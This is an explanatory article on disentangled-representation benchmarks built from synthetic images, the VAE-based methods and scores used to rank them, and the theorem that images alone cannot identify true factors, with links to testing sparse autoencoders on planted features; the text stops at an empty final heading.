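# Disentanglement benchmarks on synthetic images and what they imply for testing sparse autoencoders on planted features

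## What is a disentangled representation, and why was it tested on synthetic images?

A disentangled representation encodes data so that each number in the code responds to one property of the data and stays the same when other properties change. The idea comes from representation learning, the part of machine learning that turns raw inputs, such as the thousands of pixels in an image, into shorter lists of numbers that other programs can use more easily. For a picture of a white square on a black background, a disentangled code might hold one number for the square's horizontal position, another for its vertical position and another for its size. From about 2016, researchers proposed a series of training methods that they hoped would find such codes from images alone, without human labels. To compare the methods numerically, they used small artificial image sets in which they knew the true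 properties of each image.

### Factors, images and codes

*Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2019) describes the assumption behind this work, that images are generated in two steps. First, values for a few factors of variation, together written z, are drawn from a probability distribution P(z). A factor of variation is a property that can change independently of the others, such as an object's position or colour. Then a second process, P(x|z), produces the image x from those values. A black-and-white image of 64 × 64 pixels contains 4,096 numbers, but if it was generated from only five factors, five numbers describe it completely.

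The learning algorithm gets only the images. It has to find a function r(x) that turns an image into a short code, whose dimensions are called latents. The code counts as disentangled if changing one factor changes one latent and leaves the rest mostly unchanged. Locatello and colleagues note that the field has no agreed formal definition, and some researchers work with groups of factors instead of single ones. Most of the benchmarks are based on the one-to-one intuition.

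A code can contain all the right information and still be entangled. Suppose one latent stores the sum of a shape's horizontal and vertical positions and another stores the difference. A program could compute the exact location from those two numbers, but the code is entangled because moving the shape sideways changes both. Latents can also be statistically independent without being disentangled. Higgins, Matthey and colleagues (2017) point out in *β-VAE* that older techniques such as principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which data vary most, can produce independent latents that do not line up with the factors.

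### What researchers hoped to gain

Higgins and colleagues at Google DeepMind used apples to illustrate the appeal of disentangled representations. A simulator that sets shape, colour and size separately can produce a small green apple, a small red one or a big green one. If a code keeps those properties in separate latents, a simple classifier that uses the shape latent works equally well on all three apples. The team expected such codes to help with transfer (using one code for many tasks) and zero-shot inference (reasoning about something new by recombining familiar factors), both of which people did much better than machines.

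At IBM, Kumar, Sattigeri and Balakrishnan (2017) had more practical aims. In *Variational Inference of Disentangled Latent Concepts from Unlabeled Observations*, they suggested that a user could discard the latents for nuisance factors or change a few latents and observe the effects, and that a human expert might be able to give each latent a meaning. *Early Visual Concept Learning with Unsupervised Deep Learning* (2016), an earlier version of the DeepMind work, was motivated by neuroscience. It trained a network under constraints modelled on the brain's ventral visual pathway, including a pressure to reduce redundancy.

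Labels would make disentangling far easier, but *Disentangling by Factorising* (Kim and Mnih, 2018) gives three reasons to do without them: people learn factors of variation without labels, labelling takes human time, and human labellers can be inconsistent or miss factors that are hard for people to identify.

Much of this was expected rather than demonstrated, but *Understanding disentangling in β-VAE* (Burgess, Higgins and colleagues, 2018) cited earlier work in which disentangled codes improved transfer in reinforcement learning, including transfer from simulation to robots.

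### The image sets

Photographs are poor test data because nobody has a complete list of the factors behind a photograph of a face. Higgins and colleagues did train on photographs of celebrities, and judged the results with latent traversals, in which they changed one latent, held the others still, and looked at how the decoded picture changed. They found latents that seemed to control skin colour, image saturation, and a mix of age and gender. Kim and Mnih thought traversals were useful for spotting failures but unsuitable for ranking methods, because a fair comparison would mean inspecting them for many starting images, random seeds and points in training, and the verdict would still be subjective.

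So Higgins and colleagues built a set in which they controlled everything. Matthey, Higgins and colleagues (2017) published it as *dSprites*, and called it a "unit test", a programmer's term for a small check of one function. Each image is 64 × 64 pixels and shows one white shape on black. The contents are:

- shape: square, ellipse or heart (3 values)
- scale: from half size to full size (6 values)
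- orientation: around the full circle (40 values)
- horizontal position (32 values)
- vertical position (32 values)

Every combination of factor values appears exactly once, which gives 3 × 6 × 40 × 32 × 32 = 737,280 images. The official description also counts colour as a sixth factor, but it is always white. The images contain no noise, so the factor values determine every pixel.

The complete grid makes scoring possible. Testers can choose a factor, say scale, hold it at one value, draw the other factors at random, and check which latents stay constant. The grid has an image for every combination they might draw. Since each combination appears once, no factor carries information about another, so, for example, hearts are no more common on the left than on the right. If they were, a latent that responded only to position would appear to respond to shape as well. Each image's place in the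 stored order also gives its exact factor values, which serve as labels and are never used in training.

Other benchmarks followed the same design or reused older datasets. Burgess and Kim (2018) released the *3D Shapes Dataset*, usually known as Shapes3D, which has 480,000 colour images of an object in a room and varies floor colour, wall colour, object colour, scale, shape and orientation. Cars3D contains renderings of car models from different viewpoints. SmallNORB contains photographs of toys under different lighting and camera angles. MPI3D, which Gondal and colleagues (2019) introduced in *On the Transfer of Inductive Bias from Simulation to the Real World*, shows a robotic arm holding an object. It has real, realistically simulated and crudely simulated versions, and *Function Contrastive Learning of Transferable Meta-Representations* (2020) reports that each has 1,036,800 images over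 seven factors.

Locatello and colleagues added three harder versions of dSprites, in which the factors no longer fully determine the image. Color-dSprites gives the shape a random colour, Noisy-dSprites puts a white shape on a noisy background, and Scream-dSprites sets the shape into a random patch of Edvard Munch's painting *The Scream*. Their 2019 study, which covered more than 12,000 trained models, used all of these datasets except MPI3D, which they added in the longer version, *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020).

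These image sets are still in use. In *Structured Coupling for Flow Matching*, Sumba, Balsells-Rodas and Li (2026) tested a new image-generation method on Cars3D and Shapes3D, and their baselines included two of the older methods described below.

Kim and Mnih called their definition of disentanglement simplistic because it does not allow for correlated or hierarchical factors, and they thought it suited synthetic data better than most realistic data. They defended it on the grounds that no method had fully solved even this simple case.

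### The variational autoencoder

All six methods that Locatello and colleagues compared are modifications of the variational autoencoder (VAE). An ordinary autoencoder has an encoder network that compresses an image into a short code and a decoder network that rebuilds the image from the code. *The Beta VAE's Implicit Prior* (Hoffman, Riquelme and Johnson, 2017) describes a VAE as replacing the single code with a distribution over codes. For each latent, the encoder outputs a mean μ and a standard deviation σ, and the decoder receives a random draw, μ + σε, where ε is standard Gaussian noise. VAE papers reuse the letter z for this learned code because it is meant to estimate the true factors.

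Training maximises the following quantity, averaged over the images:

$$\mathbb{E}_{q(z|x)}\big[\log p(x|z)\big] \;-\; \mathrm{KL}\big(q(z|x)\,\|\,p(z)\big)$$

Here q(z|x) is the encoder's distribution over codes for image x, and p(x|z) is the probability the decoder assigns to the image given a code. The first term is a reconstruction score, which is high when the decoder assigns high probability to the image's actual pixels given a noisy code.

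The second term is a penalty based on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one distribution is from another and equals zero when they match. The target p(z), called the prior, is normally a standard Gaussian with independent dimensions. For a single latent, the penalty is ½(μ² + σ² − ln σ² − 1). It is zero when μ = 0 and σ = 1 for every image, but then the latent is pure noise and carries no information about the image. For a latent to carry information, its mean must vary from image to image or its noise must shrink, and either change raises the penalty. A latent with μ = 1 and σ = 0.1 has a penalty of about 2.3 nats (a nat is a unit of information, roughly 1.44 bits).

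Burgess and colleagues treat each latent as a noisy channel and the KL term as an upper bound on how much information the code can transmit about an image. When the reconstruction and KL terms have equal weight, the objective is a lower bound on the log-probability the model assigns to the data, so maximising it is also a principled way to fit a generative model. After training, researchers usually drop the noise and use the vector of means as the representation r(x).

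### What the six methods add

β-VAE changes one number. Higgins and colleagues multiplied the penalty by a factor β:

$$\mathbb{E}_{q(z|x)}\big[\log p(x|z)\big] \;-\; \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(q(z|x)\,\|\,p(z)\big)$$

With β = 1, the β-VAE is an ordinary VAE. Raising β above 1 limits how much information the code can carry and pushes the encoder's distribution closer to a prior whose dimensions are independent. The right β depends on the data. Higgins and colleagues used 4 for the dSprites shapes and 250 for celebrity faces. On the shapes, one latent came to encode horizontal position, one vertical position and one scale. Two latents shared rotation, roughly as its sine and cosine, so even this example did not have strictly one latent per factor. A high β also blurs the reconstructions because the code carries less detail.

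Burgess and colleagues hypothesized that a tighter channel aligns latents with factors because some factors matter more than others for reconstruction. The encoder then does best to give factors different amounts of capacity, and because its noise is independent across latents, it can only do that by putting them in different latents. To test part of this, they trained a simplified model that received the true dSprites factors through a channel of adjustable capacity. Below 5 nats, the channel carried only position. Scale began to appear at around 6 nats, then shape, then orientation, and by about 24 nats the reconstructions were good. This supports the claim that some factors matter more for reconstruction, but it is weaker evidence about alignment because the true factors were already separate at the input.

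Burgess and colleagues built AnnealedVAE on this result. It replaces the penalty with γ|KL − C|, where γ is a large constant. The target capacity C starts near zero and rises during training, so that the network can learn factors one at a time and still produce sharp images by the end.

FactorVAE and β-TCVAE start from the observation that the KL penalty mixes several things together. Let q(z) be the distribution of codes over the whole dataset, which papers call the aggregate posterior. Chen, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Isolating Sources of Disentanglement in VAEs*, split the average penalty into the mutual information between image and code, the total correlation, and a remainder that measures how far each latent on its own strays from the prior. The total correlation is

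$$\mathrm{KL}\Big(q(z)\,\Big\|\,\prod_j q(z_j)\Big)$$

The total correlation compares the real distribution of codes with the one that would result if each latent kept its own distribution but were independent of the others. It is zero only if the latents are independent. β-VAE penalises all three parts of the KL term more heavily, including the information about the image, which is why its pictures blur. Kim and Mnih kept the ordinary VAE objective and subtracted γ times the total correlation. Chen and colleagues applied β to the total correlation alone, which gives the same objective with γ = β − 1.

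Calculating the total correlation exactly during training takes too much computation, so FactorVAE and β-TCVAE estimate it in different ways. FactorVAE takes a batch of codes and shuffles each latent's values across the batch separately, which destroys any link between latents. It then trains a second network, the discriminator, to tell real codes from shuffled ones, and uses the discriminator's odds to compute the estimate. β-TCVAE applies a weighted formula to each training batch, which gives a biased estimate but needs no second network. Kim and Mnih warn that a low total correlation is meaningful only if the reconstructions are still good, because a code of pure noise also has zero total correlation. This applies to both methods.

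DIP-VAE, by Kumar and colleagues, uses covariances, which are simpler to calculate but capture only linear dependence. Both versions add a penalty that pushes a covariance matrix towards the identity, which would make the latents uncorrelated with variance 1. DIP-VAE-I applies the penalty to the encoder's means, and DIP-VAE-II applies it to the noisy codes. In DIP-VAE-I, every latent's mean has to vary from image to image, so if there are more latents than factors, spare latents may split a factor between them. In DIP-VAE-II, a spare latent can reach variance 1 through noise alone, so Kumar and colleagues recommend this version when latents outnumber factors.

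Researchers designed all six methods to encourage independent latents, hoping that independence would produce disentanglement. Chen and colleagues wrote in 2018 that there was no strong evidence for this link, and described their own experiments as the first to measure it.

Sparse autoencoders are networks that rewrite a language model's internal activations as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Researchers now test them in a similar way, by planting known features in artificial activations and checking whether the autoencoder recovers them. The history of the image benchmarks matters because it shows what happened when others ranked methods by this kind of test.

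## How is disentanglement scored?

A disentanglement score compares a trained encoder's latents with the true factors and reduces the comparison to one number, usually between 0 and 1. Carbonneau, Zaïdi and colleagues (2020) point out in *Measuring Disentanglement* that a new score often appears in the same paper as a new training method, to show benefits that the older scores miss. Locatello and colleagues implemented six scores for their 2019 study.

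Two of the six metrics, the BetaVAE score and the FactorVAE score, hold one factor fixed over a batch of images and check whether a simple classifier can identify that factor from the latents. The other four are the Mutual Information Gap (MIG), DCI Disentanglement, Modularity and Separated Attribute Predictability (SAP). Each builds a table of how strongly every latent relates to every factor, then applies a rule to summarise it. In the formulas, f_k is one of K factors and c_j is one of L latents.

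### Guessing the fixed factor

Higgins and colleagues introduced the BetaVAE score together with β-VAE. The procedure is:

1. Pick a factor at random, for example scale.
2. Generate two images that have the same scale and differ at random in everything else. Encode both, and take the absolute difference between the two codes, latent by latent.
3. Repeat this for a batch of pairs and average the differences.
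4. Give the averages to a linear classifier, which predicts which factor the pairs had in common.

The score is the classifier's accuracy. If one latent encodes only scale, its average difference is zero whenever scale is the common factor, so the classifier can easily predict the factor. Higgins and colleagues chose a linear classifier so that it could not do any nonlinear disentangling. Random guessing among K factors gives an accuracy of 1/K, so chance accuracy on the five dSprites factors is 0.2.

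Kim and Mnih found a serious flaw in this procedure, which can give a model full marks for separating only K − 1 of the K factors. They trained a β-VAE on dSprites that used only three latents, for horizontal position, vertical position and scale, and ignored orientation. With shape left out of the test, the model still scored 100%, because the classifier had learned that orientation was the common factor when all three latents varied.

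Their replacement, the FactorVAE score, fixes a factor at one value, encodes a batch of images, and divides each latent by its standard deviation over the whole dataset. It then records only which latent varied least in the batch. A majority-vote classifier, which needs no tuning, predicts the factor that was most often fixed when that latent varied least. On the β-VAE that ignored orientation, the classifier would now be wrong on every batch with orientation fixed, which caps the score at about 75%.

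Both scores can still be too high. Carbonneau and colleagues tested them on artificial codes, constructed directly rather than learned by a model. The codes had eight latents for eight factors, and each latent mixed two neighbouring factors. Even with a half-and-half mixture, the BetaVAE score stayed at its maximum, because fixing each factor reduced the variation in a different pair of latents and the classifier only had to recognise the pair. The FactorVAE score also remained high. A high value on either score therefore shows that each factor has a recognisable effect on the code, but not that each factor has its own latent.

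### Tables of latents and factors

MIG uses mutual information, which measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. It is zero when the two are independent. For a factor with a finite set of values, it cannot exceed the factor's entropy H(f_k), the uncertainty about the factor before anyone looks at the code. Chen and colleagues computed the mutual information I between every latent and every factor. For each factor they took the latent with the most information, subtracted the figure for the runner-up, and divided by the entropy:

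$$\mathrm{MIG}=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{1}{H(f_k)}\Big(I(c_{j(k)};f_k)-\max_{j\neq j(k)}I(c_j;f_k)\Big)$$

Here j(k) is the latent with the most information about factor k. Chen and colleagues subtract the second-highest mutual information partly to give a low score to codes that are rotated versions of the factors. In such a code, for example one whose latents hold the sum and difference of two positions, several latents carry similar amounts of information about each factor, so the gap is small. They also thought that once one latent reliably captures a factor, no other latent needs to.

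MIG scores depend on how mutual information is estimated. Chen and colleagues used the encoder's full distribution over codes and a pass through the entire dataset. In the longer 2020 version of their study, Locatello and colleagues describe using the encoder's means for 10,000 images, with each latent's values sorted into 20 bins. MIG values from the two papers are not directly comparable.

SAP, from Kumar and colleagues, applies nearly the same rule to a table of how accurately each latent, on its own, predicts each factor. Accuracy is the R² of a linear regression for continuous factors and the accuracy of a classifier for categorical ones. The score is the gap between the best and second-best latent for each factor, averaged over factors, with no division by entropy.

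Eastwood and Williams (2018), in *A Framework for the Quantitative Evaluation of Disentangled Representations*, proposed three scores, disentanglement, completeness and informativeness, together called DCI. They train a regressor to predict each factor from all the latents, then measure how much each latent contributed to the prediction. With a lasso (a linear regression that pushes unneeded weights to zero), the contribution is the size of the latent's weight. With a random forest (an average over many decision trees), it is the share of the trees' splits that use the latent. The contribution of latent j to predicting factor k is entry R_jk in a table.

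Disentanglement reads the table one latent at a time. Dividing a latent's entries by their sum gives shares P_jk, and the score is one minus the entropy of the shares:

$$D_j = 1+\sum_{k=1}^{K}P_{jk}\log_K P_{jk},\qquad D=\sum_{j}\rho_j D_j$$

D_j is 1 if latent j helps predict only one factor and 0 if it helps equally with all of them. The weight ρ_j is the latent's share of the table's total, so a dead latent, which carries no information about any factor, hardly affects the average.

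Completeness reads the same table one factor at a time. The shares Q_jk now come from dividing by the factor's total over all latents:

$$C_k = 1+\sum_{j=1}^{L}Q_{jk}\log_L Q_{jk},\qquad C=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k}C_k$$

The completeness score C_k is 1 if only one latent contributes to predicting factor k and 0 if every latent contributes equally. Informativeness is the regressor's prediction error.

The three numbers are useful together. *DCI-ES* (Eastwood, Nicolicioiu and colleagues, 2022) proves that a code equals the factors, apart from their order and signs, if it has as many latents as factors, disentanglement and completeness are both 1, and a linear regressor predicts the factors perfectly. It also points out that an even linear mixture of the factors allows perfect linear prediction but scores 0, the worst possible, on disentanglement. The mean correlation coefficient (MCC), which researchers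 also use for sparse autoencoders, is a single number and cannot separate these properties.

Modularity uses the mutual-information table, like MIG, but reads it by latent. Ridgeway and Mozer (2018), in *Learning Deep Disentangled Embeddings With the F-Statistic Loss*, compare each latent with an ideal version of itself that keeps its largest entry and has zeros elsewhere. The score for latent j is

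$$1-\frac{\sum_{k\neq k^*}I(c_j;f_k)^2}{(K-1)\,I(c_j;f_{k^*})^2}$$

where k* is the factor it knows most about. The overall score is the plain average over latents.

### A worked example

The following numbers are invented. A code has three latents and the data have two factors, each with an entropy of 1. Two latents carry horizontal position and the third carries size, with this mutual information:

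| | Horizontal position | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Latent 1 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Latent 2 | 0.7 | 0 |
| Latent 3 | 0 | 0.9 |

The MIG gap is 0.8 − 0.7 = 0.1 for position and 0.9 − 0 = 0.9 for size, so the MIG score is their mean, (0.1 + 0.9)/2 = 0.5. Modularity is 1 because each latent has information about only one factor.

The DCI rules work on any table of this kind, so we can apply them to the same numbers. Disentanglement is 1, for the same reason as Modularity. Completeness is 0.37 for position, where latents 1 and 2 have shares of 0.53 and 0.47, and 1 for size, so the average is 0.69.

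Now suppose instead that latent 1 carries both factors, with mutual information of 0.9 for each, and the other two latents are dead. The scores reverse:

| Rule | Position split over two latents | One latent carries both factors |
|---|---|---|
| MIG | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| DCI Completeness | 0.69 | 1 |
| DCI Disentanglement | 1 | 0 |
| Modularity | 1 | 0 (latent 1) |

MIG and Completeness fall when a factor is spread over several latents, whereas Disentanglement and Modularity fall when a latent mixes several factors. The second code is badly entangled, but its MIG is still 0.9.

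Carbonneau and colleagues got the same split in scores with artificial codes. When they copied each of four factors exactly into two latents, MIG and SAP were both 0 and Modularity was 1. DCI, computed with random forests, was 1 for disentanglement and 0.7 for completeness. When they copied each of two factors into four latents, completeness fell to 0.4, but MIG and SAP stayed at 0 because they measure the gap between the top two latents, which is zero with either two or four copies.

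Researchers disagree about whether encoding one factor in several latents is a fault. Ridgeway and Mozer accept that a compact code is easier to interpret, but they leave compactness out of their definition of disentanglement. Their example is the orientation of an object. A single number from 0° to 360° puts 359° and 1° at opposite ends of the scale, while a sine and a cosine keep them close together. On dSprites, β-VAE encoded rotation in two latents in roughly this way. In Carbonneau and colleagues' tests, a perfect sine-and-cosine code had a MIG of 0. A model that encodes orientation like this can therefore get an average MIG of at most about 0.8 over the five dSprites factors, even if it separates the other four perfectly. Eastwood and Williams, who do score compactness (they call it completeness), concede that models with a standard Gaussian prior cannot be expected to put a circular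 factor into one latent.

### Noisy and uninformative codes

A low score can mean that the latents hold little information, even if they aren't entangled. *Mutual Information Collapse Explains Disentanglement Failure in β-VAEs* (2026) analyses a simplified case in which all relations are linear and all variables are Gaussian. In this case, MIG and SAP both shrink to zero as the encoder passes on less information, because the values whose gap they measure also shrink to zero. High β pushes a β-VAE's encoder to pass on less information, so a low MIG at high β could mean either that the latents mix factors or that they hold very little information.

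Modularity has the opposite weakness because it divides by the latent's own largest entry. A latent with mutual information of 0.01 for one factor and zero for the rest therefore gets a perfect 1. Carbonneau and colleagues gradually replaced a perfect code with random noise and found Modularity too optimistic in most of their experiments. DCI with a lasso also gave pure noise more than 0.3 for both disentanglement and completeness, because the lasso set only some of the useless weights to zero and the resulting uneven table looked like structure.

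For this reason, any of these scores should be reported with informativeness or some other check that the code predicts the factors at all. Ridgeway and Mozer paired Modularity with such a check, which they called explicitness. Locatello and colleagues used Modularity without explicitness, as the part of the pair that corresponds to disentanglement.

### How far the scores agree

Locatello and colleagues calculated rank correlations, which measure how similarly two scores order the same models. All the scores except Modularity correlated with each other, strongly on dSprites, Color-dSprites and Scream-dSprites and mildly on the other datasets. BetaVAE and FactorVAE, which use similar procedures, correlated especially closely, as did MIG and DCI Disentanglement. The 2020 version added a seventh score, the Interventional Robustness Score, which measures how far a latent moves when factors it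 should not depend on change. This score did not correlate well with the others.

Metrics that correlate over thousands of models can still disagree widely about individual models. Locatello and colleagues show two models trained on Shapes3D whose latent traversals look about equally disentangled. The FactorVAE model had a MIG of 0.66 and the DIP-VAE-I model had 0.33, but their DCI Disentanglement scores were 0.77 and 0.94, which reverses the ranking.

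Carbonneau and colleagues trained 36 β-VAEs on each of Cars3D and SmallNORB, varying β and the number of latents, and ranked them by each score. Many of the rankings were only weakly related and some were negatively correlated, so two people using different scores could have picked different models. The values of β ranged from 0.001 to 100, which probably produced some codes that carried almost no information. The scores are most erratic on such codes, so they may disagree less on sensibly trained models.

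### Separating the table from the rule

When two table-based scores disagree, the cause could be the table or the rule that summarises it. In the 2020 version of their study, Locatello and colleagues separated these two causes by applying every rule to every table. For instance, they applied the DCI rule to the mutual-information table that MIG uses.

When computed from the same table, MIG, SAP and DCI Completeness always agreed strongly with each other, while MIG and SAP agreed less well with DCI Disentanglement. Locatello and colleagues concluded that MIG and SAP measure completeness, as in the worked example. This was not visible in the unmodified scores, where MIG appeared closer to DCI Disentanglement than to SAP. The difference came from SAP's table, which has many intermediate values where the other tables have values near zero. Locatello and colleagues suspect that these values come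 from spurious correlations and trouble fitting a separate classifier to every latent.

Changing the table while keeping the rule also changed the ranking of models, by an amount that depended on the dataset. The rules from MIG and SAP were less sensitive to the choice of table than those from DCI and Modularity. Different tables can also show different factors as the most entangled in the same model. For one well-disentangled Shapes3D model, these were object colour and size in a table based on boosted decision trees, but viewing angle and wall colour in the mutual-information table.

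Eastwood and Williams's original results show the same problem on a small scale. They compared an ordinary VAE with a β-VAE on rendered images of a teapot. Disentanglement was 0.67 for the VAE and 0.66 for the β-VAE with the lasso table, but 0.86 and 0.90 with the random-forest table, so the ranking reversed even though the codes were the same. These gaps are too small for either ranking to mean much, but papers have often ranked methods on differences of a few hundredths.

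The scores agree more than one would expect, given that completeness and disentanglement are different properties. Locatello and colleagues explain this by the kinds of codes that VAEs tend to learn. Most had either one latent per factor, which gets high scores of both kinds, or many latents mixed with many factors, which gets low scores of both kinds. Codes like the two in the worked example, where disentanglement and completeness differ, were less common. The agreement therefore depends partly on these models and might not hold for a different kind of network. Of the options they tested, Locatello and colleagues recommend the DCI rule, ideally applied to both the tree-based and the mutual-information tables.

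### What every score needs

All of these scores require the true factors. BetaVAE and FactorVAE need the full generator, or a complete grid like the one in dSprites. The four table-based scores can work with a fixed set of images if each image is labelled with every factor. Locatello and colleagues found that the scores were stable from run to run with 10,000 labelled examples and much less stable with 100.

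Labeling only some of the factors can also distort a score. Carbonneau and colleagues took a perfect eight-factor code and scored it against fewer and fewer of its factors. Most scores did not change, but Modularity dropped because it penalizes latents that encode unlabeled factors.

Kim and Mnih acknowledged that a score based on true factors is unavailable when those factors are unknown, which is the situation unsupervised disentangling is meant for. They hoped such scores could serve as a gold standard for checking a future score that needed no labels. In 2018, they wrote that looking at latent traversals was the only workable option for ordinary photographs.

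## Why can images alone not reveal the true factors?

Unlike the scores, the training methods use only the images. In 2019, Locatello and colleagues proved that, in general, images do not contain enough information to determine the true factors. For any set of independent factors that produced the images, there is a different set, each factor depending on all the original ones, that could have produced the same images with the same frequencies. Statisticians call such factors unidentifiable, and they remain so even if we ignore harmless changes such as reordering or rescaling.

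### The theorem

Let the data have d factors, written z = (z₁, …, z_d). The theorem has three conditions:

- There are at least two factors, since a single factor has nothing to mix with.
- The factors are independent.
- The factors have a probability density. Roughly, they vary continuously, like a position along a line, instead of jumping between a few separate values.

In symbols, d > 1 and p(z) = ∏ p(zᵢ). Under these conditions there are infinitely many functions f, from the set of possible factor values to itself, that produce new factors ẑ = f(z) with the following properties:

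- f is a bijection, so every value of z corresponds to exactly one value of ẑ and no information is lost.
- For all i and j, and for almost every u,

$$\frac{\partial f_i(u)}{\partial u_j}\neq 0$$

- For every u,

$$P(z\le u)=P(f(z)\le u)$$

The condition on the derivatives means that a small change in any one of the original factors z changes every new factor in ẑ. The condition on the probabilities means that the new factors have the same joint distribution as the original ones, so they are also independent. A code that is disentangled with respect to z is therefore completely entangled with respect to ẑ, and there is no statistical reason to call one set more real than the other.

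### How the proof works

The proof builds f in three steps. F_j is the cumulative distribution function of factor j, which gives the probability that the factor is at or below a given value, and Φ is that of a standard normal distribution.

1. Turn each factor into a standard normal variable, y_j = Φ⁻¹(F_j(z_j)). This replaces a value at, say, the 90th percentile of its own distribution with the value at the 90th percentile of the normal.
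2. Multiply y by an orthogonal matrix A that has no zero entries. Orthogonal matrices rotate or reflect space without stretching it, and because A has no zeros, every entry of Ay combines all the entries of y.
3. Undo step 1 for each coordinate, ẑᵢ = Fᵢ⁻¹(Φ((Ay)ᵢ)).

Step 2 works because the joint distribution of independent standard normal variables is round. It looks the same after any rotation, so the entries of Ay are also independent standard normals. Most distributions do not have this symmetry. For example, the values of two independent uniform factors fill a square, and rotating the square by 45 degrees gives a diamond. In a diamond, an extreme value of one coordinate forces the other towards the middle, so the coordinates are no longer independent. Step 1 therefore converts the factors to normal variables, which stay independent when rotated, and step 3 converts the rotated variables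 back to the original distribution.

Steps 1 and 3 treat each coordinate separately, so all the mixing comes from A. By the chain rule, the derivative of ẑᵢ with respect to z_j is A_ij multiplied by positive numbers, so it is nonzero whenever A_ij is. To show that there are infinitely many suitable matrices, Locatello and colleagues used Householder reflections, A = I − 2vvᵀ, where v is a vector of length 1. A has no zero entries as long as no entry of v is 0 or ±√½, and infinitely many vectors satisfy this.

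### An example with two factors

Take images of a small white square whose horizontal and vertical positions are independent and uniform between 0 and 1. For A, use

$$A=\frac{1}{\sqrt2}\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\1&-1\end{pmatrix}$$

which is a 45-degree rotation with one axis flipped. It replaces the two normal variables with their sum and their difference, each divided by √2.

| Position (horizontal, vertical) | As standard normals | After mixing | New factors |
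|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.5) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0.5, 0.5) |
| (0.5, 0.9) | (0, 1.28) | (0.91, −0.91) | (0.82, 0.18) |
| (0.9, 0.9) | (1.28, 1.28) | (1.81, 0) | (0.97, 0.50) |

A square in the centre has a value of 0.5 on both new factors, the same as on the original ones. Moving it straight up to a vertical position of 0.9 changes both new factors, one from 0.5 to 0.82 and the other from 0.5 to 0.18. Moving it sideways from there changes both again.

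Now suppose that a decoder G draws the square at whatever position it receives. A second decoder can take the new factors, undo the mixing and then draw:

$$\hat G(\hat z)=G\big(f^{-1}(\hat z)\big)$$

When the second decoder receives (0.82, 0.18), it recovers (0.5, 0.9) and draws the same picture that G would have drawn. Since z and ẑ are both uniform over the unit square, the two models produce every picture with the same probability:

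$$P(x)=\int p(x|z)\,p(z)\,dz=\int p(x|\hat z)\,p(\hat z)\,d\hat z$$

An encoder that outputs the horizontal and vertical positions is perfectly disentangled if G made the images, and completely entangled if the second decoder made them. Horizontal and vertical position seem more natural to people, but that preference does not come from the distribution of images.

Collecting more images does not help. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2020) point out in *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* that the result holds even with infinite data, whereas simple supervised methods such as nearest-neighbour classifiers converge in that limit.

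Requiring independent latents, as all six methods do, does not help either, because the total correlation that FactorVAE and β-TCVAE penalise is zero for both z and ẑ. VAEs are especially vulnerable because their prior is already a standard Gaussian, so a rotation is enough, without steps 1 and 3. *Variational Autoencoders and Nonlinear ICA* (Khemakhem et al., 2019) describes how the decoder can absorb such a rotation as its first operation, which changes the code for each image but not the distribution of images. The paper also proves that a model of this kind is unidentifiable with any prior, Gaussian or not, that does not depend on another observed variable.

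### Older results on separating mixed sources

Statisticians had already met this problem in independent component analysis (ICA), which tries to recover independent sources from observed mixtures of them. Linear ICA assumes that x = As, where s holds the sources and A is an unknown invertible matrix. Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti (2023), in *Identifiability of Latent-Variable and Structural-Equation Models*, explain that the sources can be identified, up to order, sign and scale, if at most one of them is Gaussian. A sum of independent variables is, loosely speaking, closer to a Gaussian than the variables themselves, so an algorithm can find the sources by looking for the least Gaussian combinations. In the example of the white square, a linear mixture can turn the uniform square of positions into a diamond, which makes the mixing detectable.

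This evidence is lost if the mixing can be nonlinear. The function f in the theorem mixes the two positions completely, but its output is still uniformly distributed over a square.

Darmois showed in 1952 that independence alone cannot identify the true factors. Suppose the observed variables are people's heights and weights. Keep height as it is, and replace weight with each person's weight percentile among people of the same height. The percentile is uniform at every height, so it is independent of height, and the two together determine weight. Height and percentile therefore qualify as independent components. The same procedure also works starting from weight, or from the sum of height and weight, and each starting point gives different components. Hyvärinen, Sasaki and Turner (2018), in *Nonlinear ICA Using Auxiliary Variables*, call it absurd that any observed variable could count as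 a component on independence alone.

Hyvärinen and Pajunen showed in *On existence and uniqueness of solutions in nonlinear independent component analysis* (1998, full version 1999) that there are always infinitely many solutions if the mixing function is unrestricted. Locatello and colleagues acknowledged that their theorem might not surprise readers who knew this work. They added an explicit construction in which every new factor depends on every old one, whereas Darmois's procedure leaves its starting variable unmixed.

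### What the theorem does not rule out

The theorem, which applies to arbitrary generators, proves that a mixed alternative always exists, but a learning algorithm might still tend to find the unmixed one. In the example, the second decoder has to undo the mixing before it can draw anything, so the direct route might be easier for a network to learn. Locatello and colleagues concluded that disentangling needs inductive biases in both the model and the data. The model has to favour some solutions over others that fit equally well, and the data have to be of a kind for which the favoured solutions are the true ones. If the data don't suit the model's bias, a method could consistently find the wrong factors. Sparse autoencoders also depend on a bias, the assumption that only a few features are active on any one input.

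Limiting the generator is another way to remove the ambiguity. Linear ICA does this by allowing only linear mixing. Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti also list results for piecewise linear mixing and for mixing in which each source affects only a few observed variables. However, some limits are too strict to be useful. If the mixing function's matrix of derivatives must be orthogonal everywhere, the function can only rotate or reflect its input and add a constant.

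The theorem's definition of "completely entangled" is easy to satisfy because it requires only nonzero derivatives. A rotation by a hundredth of a degree would satisfy it and hardly change the disentanglement scores. The 45-degree example shows that severe mixing is also possible, but the theorem gives no information about how much mixing to expect from a trained network.

The theorem does not strictly apply to dSprites, whose factors take discrete values and have no density, but a similar argument shows that they are still not identifiable. If a and b number the 32 horizontal and 32 vertical positions from 0 to 31, we can define new factors a + b and a + 2b, both wrapping around to 0 after 31. Each pair (a, b) gives a different new pair, so all 1,024 combinations are still equally likely and the new factors are independent. Moving one position horizontally or vertically changes both new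 factors. They are much less natural than the originals, since neighbouring positions can have labels at opposite ends of the scale, but ruling them out for that reason means adding an assumption.

Locatello and colleagues proved the theorem only for independent factors. They expected a similar result to hold for dependent ones.

### Which extra information makes the factors identifiable?

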